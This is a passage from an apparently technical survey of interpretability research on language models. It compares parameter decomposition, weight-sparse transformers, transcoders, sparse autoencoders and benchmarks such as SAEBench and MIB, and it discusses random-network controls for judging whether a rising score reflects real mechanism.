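| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Subcomponents that many tokens need |
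| Remainder size | 10,000,000 | The average squared entry of Δ |

The weights differ so much because the terms are on very different scales. At the end of training, the average squared entry of Δ was about 0.0000024, while the importance term was about 1,100.

The frequency-minimality term is new in VPD. Without it, some subcomponents served two unrelated functions, depending on whether their reading was strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata had the same problem with neurons and counted their two poles separately. VPD instead uses the term to encourage such subcomponents to split. For a subcomponent that is fully needed on *s* tokens, the term is *s* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *s*), before averaging over the batch. Splitting one subcomponent needed on eight tokens into two needed on four tokens each lowers the total from 25.4 to 18.6 and leaves the importance term unchanged.

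### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. The rest are in the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, which they did not decompose.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. A token needed 205 of them on average. Standard linear algebra can also split these matrices into at most 18,432 rank-one pieces, but almost every token would use nearly all of them.

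The model's loss depends on which subcomponents stay on. All the masked versions in the table leave out the remainder.

| Mask | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

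Together, the subcomponents almost completely reproduce the weights. Keeping only those with an importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 6.7% to 5.3%, the level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The random masks do better partly because they leave unneeded subcomponents about half on.

The group could easily have improved some of these figures. They say that training directly on the importance-based masks makes reconstruction under those masks almost perfect, but that this doesn't show the subcomponents capture more of the model's computation. A lower loss in a later paper could therefore come from training on the same masks used to measure it.

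One of their examples shows how misleading the easier, importance-based masks can be. After an opening angle bracket and "u, v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of attention subcomponents in the second layer lowers this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from a circuit they had extracted for this prediction. With importance-based masks, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the second layer didn't matter. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the real model. Selecting the circuit with importance-based masks gave only 14 subcomponents, but that circuit failed completely under adversarial masks, which shows that a circuit can be smaller because it is less complete.

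VPD can also explain some of what attention does. One attention head in the second layer attends mainly to the previous token. The group traced this to two subcomponents, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that each span several heads. Removing their joint contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

The number of subcomponents in use appears to level off. When the group varied the number available from half to four times the original in further runs, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, though this count used a different rule for which subcomponents are live. This stability is encouraging for anyone who wants to estimate what share of a model has been explained. Dictionaries, by contrast, keep yielding more latents as they grow.

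But different runs do not produce the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score about 0.01. They think there may be many equally faithful decompositions of one network. If so, two teams could find the same number of parts in a model but disagree about what those parts are.

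Labelling every subcomponent would not fully explain the model either. Subcomponents interact through the model's nonlinear functions. The group's graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition withstands a brief adversarial search but not a long one. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents do far more damage than replacing the model with uniform guessing.

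Bushnaq and colleagues want better figures than these, but not complete robustness. Under superposition, circuits that the model isn't using still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each shift a score by 0.01, half up and half down, so that they cancel. An unrestricted optimiser could remove the 5,000 that push down, leaving a shift of 50. The only way to prevent this would be to class idle circuits as important, but then the description of each token would include most of the model.

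The arithmetic is the same as for the cancelling pairs, so it can't distinguish real faults from noise. The group instead looks for damage that recurs across texts. In the evaluation, the optimiser must use the same values of *r* for all 128 texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit accidental noise in a single text. The group also suggests judging robustness by the removals someone might actually make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology.

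This is sensible, but it means no score marks a decomposition as complete. Researchers can still compare two decompositions of the same model after 20 steps of the same search, but a better optimiser would make the scores worse even if the decomposition stayed the same.

The other obvious limit is size. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times larger, but its method differs from VPD in two ways. It ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, partly because weights alone allow many different decompositions, although parameter decomposition was meant to avoid relying on those features. It is also trained on a local target at the matrix under study, while VPD compares the whole model's predictions.

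### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method for studying it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then usually keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training.

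The models learned from Python code, and the group wrote 20 simple tasks for them, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of units that can reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else mean-ablated. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The main metric is the number of edges in this circuit, where an edge is one nonzero weight joining two units. The group takes the geometric mean over the 20 tasks so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate the result. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models (whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance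 on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket after a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also made this mistake. Using the mechanism to predict an unseen mistake is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count. But the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day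 on each.

### The frontier and its cost

Gao and colleagues plot circuit size against the model's loss on ordinary code. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and capability. This improves the whole tradeoff between them, which is closer to real progress than a better score on one measure alone.

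Training the weight-sparse models on more data made them better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger. The group also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow the gap but not close it, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method can't fully explain frontier models or produce interpretable ones at that level. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that larger models share. In *the difference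 between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the need for special training is a downside, but that the group accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

Some methods connect this work with ordinary models using less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. They call these results preliminary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and makes its attention sparser while preserving its original loss. The resulting circuits use fewer attention heads and connections, but the procedure leaves other parts of the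 model mostly unchanged.

### Later checks on sparse models

Edge counts depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model. A stricter test than mean ablation would set the unused units to values from other texts, and early results from Gao and colleagues suggested that this test is much harder to pass. Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) replicated the main results but also presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's real computations.

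Other measures of interpretability can get worse as circuits get smaller. Gao and colleagues tested whether each unit in a circuit could work as a simple switch with two possible values, which would remove the need to explain the strength of its activation. Setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but generally made their units less switch-like, though the results were noisy. Whether a sparser model is easier to understand therefore depends partly on the metric.

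In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) dropped the 20 tasks and asked whether a person could understand single weights across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

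Each rule is tested by restoring the removed weight only on tokens where the rule applies, and then only on the other tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 8, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 1, the rule's score is the lower of 8/10 and 1 − 1/10, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all tokens.

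| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on the Pile | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. The sparse model does better on every measure, and its lead grows from less than twofold to more than sixfold as the test gets stricter. Most of the dense models' apparent successes were rules that fitted one sample of text but not others.

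These percentages cover only the nonzero weights. About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, and they need no explanation because they do nothing. Counting them as understood would have raised the code model's figure from 15% to more than 99%.

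## Direct comparisons between units of analysis

About 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse code model pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest test, and about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons pass Cammarata's. Both the models and the tests differ, so these figures don't show that neurons are easier to understand than weights. A fair comparison has to score both units of analysis on the same model with the same test. Few studies have done this, and any attempt to join one method's progress curve to the next depends on such comparisons.

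### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on the MLPs of small open models, with the same text and the same number of latents. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the MLP's output, while the transcoder has the harder task of predicting that output from the MLP's input. The paper also introduces the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output, so the latents have to supply only what the linear map can't.

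Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for about 500 latents from each dictionary, using 40 examples per latent, spread evenly over ten levels of activation. In the detection test, it used an explanation to judge which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of the texts do, so random guessing scores 50%. The group also put each dictionary's output into the running model and measured how much the loss rose.

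| Model | Active latents | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

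The skip transcoder scores best in every row on both measures. Its explanations also remain more accurate on weak activations, which many earlier tests of neurons left out.

The plain transcoder's results were more mixed. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, it scored 78.7% on detection, well above the autoencoder, but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the autoencoder did. With 64 active latents, the loss increase rose to 1.46%. More active latents should have made the increase smaller, so that run may have trained badly.

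The skip transcoder's better reconstruction relies partly on a dense linear map, a drawback that the table doesn't show. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting this map to future work. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder explained 67% of the variance against 17% for the autoencoder, but some of that 67% comes from the linear map rather than from latents that a person could label. Anthropic's similar experiment on GPT-2 had lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score.

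Neither method did consistently better on other tests. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the score for feature absorption (lower is better) was 81% for the autoencoder and 5% for the skip transcoder. In layer 14 it was 0.1% for the autoencoder and 52% for the skip transcoder, so testing only one of these layers would have shown a large advantage for one method.

The detection scores also depend on the quality of the explanations, as OpenAI's neuron scores did. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, raises this problem for dictionaries too. Using one explainer for both dictionaries only partly solves it, because transcoder latents might be easier to describe in a sentence without being any closer to having a single meaning.

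The comparison also covers only autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The large dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on the residual stream, so this result can't be used to extend their curves.

### Parameter subcomponents against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their own 67-million-parameter model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in loss at different levels of sparsity. A transcoder latent covers a whole MLP while a subcomponent covers part of one weight matrix, so it isn't obvious what should count as one active unit. They therefore counted in three ways.

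The simplest count is the number of active units per module, where a module is a transcoder layer or a weight matrix. Suppose every module has ten active units.

Another measure is the number of units that help to rebuild one MLP's output. A per-layer transcoder uses its ten latents. VPD uses 20 subcomponents, because an MLP has two weight matrices. A cross-layer transcoder uses 40 latents for the fourth layer, since latents from all four layers write to it.

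The last count is the number of parameters in the active units. A per-layer latent in this model has 1,536 parameters, because it reads one direction of 768 numbers and writes another. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, from one direction of 768 numbers and one of 3,072. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, because it reads one direction of 768 numbers and writes four.

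VPD had the lowest loss at a given sparsity under all three counts, so the result is unlikely to come from a convenient definition of a unit. It could still come from differences in training. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which is also what the loss measures, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to transcoders.

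They therefore retrained the transcoders to preserve final predictions too, and VPD's clear lead disappeared. When every transcoder received the original model's activations as input, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. These increases lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth and a third, respectively.

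However, the retrained transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. The table shows the rise in loss for VPD and for per-layer transcoders.

| Method | Every layer reads original activations | Later layers read earlier errors | Only one MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 | — |
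| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 | — |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | — | 0.56–0.99 | 0.13–0.19 |

A rise of 3 in the loss cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 95%. The group concludes that a transcoder trained with earlier errors learns to compensate for them, so it does more than imitate the MLP. That seems right, but VPD trains on a wide variety of partly removed weights, while each transcoder trained under one condition. A transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions might be more stable, so the table compares training procedures as well as units.

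Retraining also changed how easy the latents were to interpret. The group gave a language model several texts that activate a unit and one intruder that doesn't, and asked it to find the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, but only after the group ignored causal importances below 0.1. They scored better than the latents of the retrained transcoders, which are the ones that beat VPD on loss.

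Ordinary transcoders find the same units from different random starts more consistently than VPD does. Latents in per-layer transcoders had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, while the directions that VPD's subcomponents read and write averaged about 0.5. Retraining the per-layer transcoders for final predictions lowered their average similarity to 0.44.

This low consistency weakens some of the evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. The group measured splitting as the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one, which was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and many subcomponents probably have no match that close even in a second run of the same size. Those subcomponents can't count as split, which could make VPD's share low even if splitting occurred. The steady number of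 live subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits by using activations from inside the MLP instead of its output. They suggest this is because each activation inside the MLP passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors aligning concepts with single neurons. Each entry of the output is a weighted mixture of all those neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on the entries one by one, so nothing in particular favors aligning a concept with a single entry.

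The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of short sentences for each of four kinds of subject–verb agreement and 40 more pairs for evaluation. With the usual method of choosing units, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents.

That method, called integrated gradients, compares two versions of an input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 after "The parent" and 4 after "The parents". The method moves the activation from 0 to 4 in ten steps and measures at each step how much the model's preference for "are" changes per unit of activation. If the average is 0.3 points, the neuron's score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The circuit consists of the units with the highest scores. These estimates can be noisy in deep models, and every step requires another pass through the network.

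RelP, the alternative, needs only one such pass. It freezes everything an attribution graph freezes, plus part of each neuron's nonlinear function, and measures the response through the resulting simpler model. It also corrects for multiplication. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the usual calculation credits each number with 12, which totals 24. RelP halves each credit to 6 so that the total matches the output.

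With RelP, circuits of only about 200 neurons closed the gap with the autoencoders. The group ran the final tests on the original model, so RelP's simplifications can't have inflated the result. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion. Neurons also did well when the group chose them without paired sentences, which matters because most real behaviour doesn't come in such pairs.

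RelP improved circuits made of neurons, slightly improved circuits made of latents from MLP outputs, and did not improve circuits made of latents from the residual stream. A researcher using integrated gradients instead would therefore have ranked autoencoders ahead of neurons on the same model and task. The rules for counting units may have favoured the autoencoders, because a circuit could include an autoencoder's unexplained error term as a single unit.

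A small number of neurons can also have many connections between them. When the group started with 1,000 neurons and removed the weaker connections, it had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example with a similar question, for which their method selected 257 neurons in the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed the same six groups that Anthropic had found with cross-layer transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

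This agreement is encouraging, but someone who knew the earlier diagram chose the 23 neurons, and the agreement is not a numerical comparison with transcoders. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic never ran the obvious comparison, which is to put neurons through the same tracing method as transcoders. The Anthropic group did compare the two, but it selected the neurons by how strongly they fired. Arora and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how much autoencoders have improved on neurons for tracing circuits. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may have come from comparing new units with a weak baseline.

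### SAEBench and the failure of proxy scores

Even among sparse autoencoders, the best design depends on the metric. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 autoencoders, mostly on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The table shows their seven main metrics and how a larger dictionary usually affects each one.

| Metric | What it tests | Effect of a larger dictionary |
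|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description helps a language model pick out texts that activate a latent | Better |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent matches a known concept, such as sentiment | Little difference |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent misses cases that fit its label | Worse |
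| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier relying on an irrelevant clue | Worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Worse |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else | Unclear; depends strongly on the layer |

The test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it has partly learned to recognise gender. Researchers remove the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained properly would reach 90%, the score is 15/30 = 0.5. A high score requires the dictionary to store gender separately from profession.

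Loss recovered predicts the other scores poorly, though researchers had mostly judged new designs by measures of this kind. The clearest example is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It recovers less of the loss than the TopK design that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Yet at the usual levels of sparsity, it came first on absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlations, targeted perturbation and an eighth test called RAVEL, which checks whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others.

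The ranking also reversed for the original ReLU design, which was the worst at recovering loss but the best at sparse probing when more than 200 latents were active. Results also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlations in Gemma 2 2B did not appear in Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may represent the tested concepts too weakly.

These results make it harder to read the smooth scaling curves for dictionaries as progress. As dictionaries grow, reconstruction improves and single latents become easier to describe, but most designs get worse at separating concepts. The group trained every dictionary on the same amount of data, so the larger ones may have been undertrained. But the same three metrics also worsened with size in Google DeepMind's public Gemma dictionaries, which go up to 1 million latents.

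The group rejects averaging the seven scores into one because the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench mostly compares dictionaries with one another. The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also accepts circuits and other ways of dividing up a network. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

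The benchmark compares circuits made of different parts by measuring their sizes in connections. Including a whole component, such as an attention head, counts as including all its outgoing connections. If it has 100 of them, including a quarter of the entries in its output counts as 25 connections. This convention makes sizes comparable, but it doesn't show that 25 full connections are as hard to understand as 100 connections that each carry a quarter of the output.

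The benchmark then measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and calculates two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. For example, if faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, the ratio is 1.1 and the distance is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. A faithfulness of 1.4 improves the ratio because the circuit does the task better than the full model, but it worsens the distance because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

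Which unit does better can depend on which of these scores is used. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from whole components reached a ratio of 1.87, while those built from separate connections reached 1.05 with the comparable method. On distance, the connections were ahead by 0.14 to 0.33. This reversal is an exception, since whole components did poorly on most other tasks, but both scores come from the same model and questions.

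*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which the organisers invited other teams to compete on the benchmark. One team was strongest on the performance ratio and another on the distance, and the organisers declared no overall winner.

The track for variables swaps parts of a model's activations between inputs. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of its activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

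The raw entries of the model's activations scored higher here than autoencoder latents, averaged over layers, in all 16 combinations of model and variable that allow the comparison. These covered arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2 2B, the raw entries scored 84% and the latents 73%. Using only the best layer changes a few of these results. For a city's continent in the same model, the raw entries led by 66% to 64% on average, but the latents led by 72% to 71% at the best layer.

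Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any raw entry of any activation list. Most of their tests used the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons in which Arora and colleagues found small circuits. The score also doesn't reward using fewer entries. The result therefore shows that an autoencoder isn't needed to locate these variables, but it doesn't show that a single raw entry has a clear meaning.

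The most accurate of the original methods was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of the variable the researcher wants to find. This gives it an advantage over autoencoders, whose latents are fixed before anyone chooses a variable. By November 2025, a team that added a nonlinear step to this method had raised the average score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70%. The model, task and scoring rule stayed the same, so the two scores belong on one progress curve. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

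### Why a ranking is not a conversion factor

A conversion factor would let researchers translate scores for one unit into equivalent scores for another, and so continue a curve after the field changes units. This would work only if the relationship between the scores stayed roughly constant across models. Paulo and colleagues scored the same two units on four models, which allows a simple check.

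The skip transcoder's loss increase was 88% of the autoencoder's in Pythia-410M, 67% in Llama 3.2 1B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. Applying the Pythia-410M ratio to the autoencoder's 1.60% increase in Gemma would predict a 1.40% increase for the skip transcoder, but the measured increase was 0.53%. The prediction ranks the two methods correctly but overestimates the skip transcoder's loss increase by a factor of more than two. The lead on detection also varied, from about 14 percentage points in one Pythia-160M comparison to about 4 in Gemma. Differences in dictionary size between models may account for some of the variation, but a conversion factor would have to work despite such differences.

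Combining several comparisons is riskier still. On Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders had better explanations than autoencoders, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders had better explanations than MLP neurons. Skip transcoders therefore probably beat neurons on this measure, but the two leads can't be meaningfully added because the groups used different dictionaries and different language models as judges. Arora and colleagues found no advantage for autoencoders over neurons on circuits in the same model, so the ranking doesn't hold on other measures.

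VPD can't be added to this chain of comparisons yet, because it has been compared with transcoders on only one small model, which none of the other studies used. A first step would be to compare neurons, autoencoders, transcoders and VPD on Gemma 2 2B, with the same judge, the same rule for selecting units and several levels of sparsity. Repeating the comparison on a second and third model would show whether any of the gaps between the four stay constant enough to use as a conversion factor.

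## Controls and known mechanisms: what a rising score shows

A method can score higher than others on every test without finding more of a network's real mechanism. To check for this, researchers run the method on a network that has learned nothing, or on one whose mechanism they already know.

### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of random versions of the same models. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Another version was Pythia before training. As a further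 control, they fed the trained model pure noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each dictionary, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the latent. The trained and random networks often got similar scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either.

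The interpretability scores also rose with model size in the random networks. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger models had larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. Whatever the cause, this score would have risen with model size even if none of the models had learned anything.

Much of the structure probably comes from the text. A random network with fixed embeddings still responds to "goat" in a similar way each time, so a latent can fire on "goat", and an explanation that mentions goats will be correct. In toy experiments, random layers preserved the sparse structure of their inputs and seemed to add more.

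Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained networks from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if a latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, whose latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone doesn't identify a trained model, because the noise control had it too.

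The result also depends on the model. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The gap was also wider in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. Other measures can distinguish trained from random versions of larger models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in raw activations, without a dictionary. None of its 175 features reached the required score in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) found that dictionary directions were more unevenly arranged for a trained model than for its random copy at all ten layers compared, but it tested only one pair of models.

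*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. In its most successful baseline, the latents' directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. On Gemma 2 2B, one autoencoder trained this way had an interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Another, with a different design, explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for its fully trained counterpart.

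These directions can still be partly learned. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, explained variance fell to 58%, and scores on RAVEL, the test of editing single facts, fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But scores for probing a concept with one latent hardly fell, and at one sparsity level the frozen and trained dictionaries both scored 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

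### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. The remedy it proposes is to compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks instead of with guessing. If *T* is the method's score and *B* is the number of random networks, the p-value is

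$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks can give a value below 0.05, because *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches or beats the real one.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But at no layer did the results differ significantly from those for 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and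 survives a pass through random layers.

A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. With this control, the result supports a narrow claim about what the model's layers add, rather than the broad claim that the model represents geography.

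Researchers can also randomise a single block, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels. These controls test different things, so the paper recommends that researchers report which they used. Several need no retraining, so they're practical even for large models. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

Random controls don't solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Its example is a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is ablated, the other still gives the right output every time. Both one-unit circuits are therefore perfectly faithful and as small as possible, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

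A researcher can tell the circuits apart by changing one unit by hand. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units passes every such test. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which units to change.

### Planted features

When researchers plant the features themselves, they can count how many a dictionary finds. The dictionary's score can improve even as it finds fewer features, as a small example shows. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0, 1). They are active together on half of the tokens, A alone on a quarter, and B alone on a quarter, always at strength 1. The dictionary has two latents and no offset, and only one latent can be active per token.

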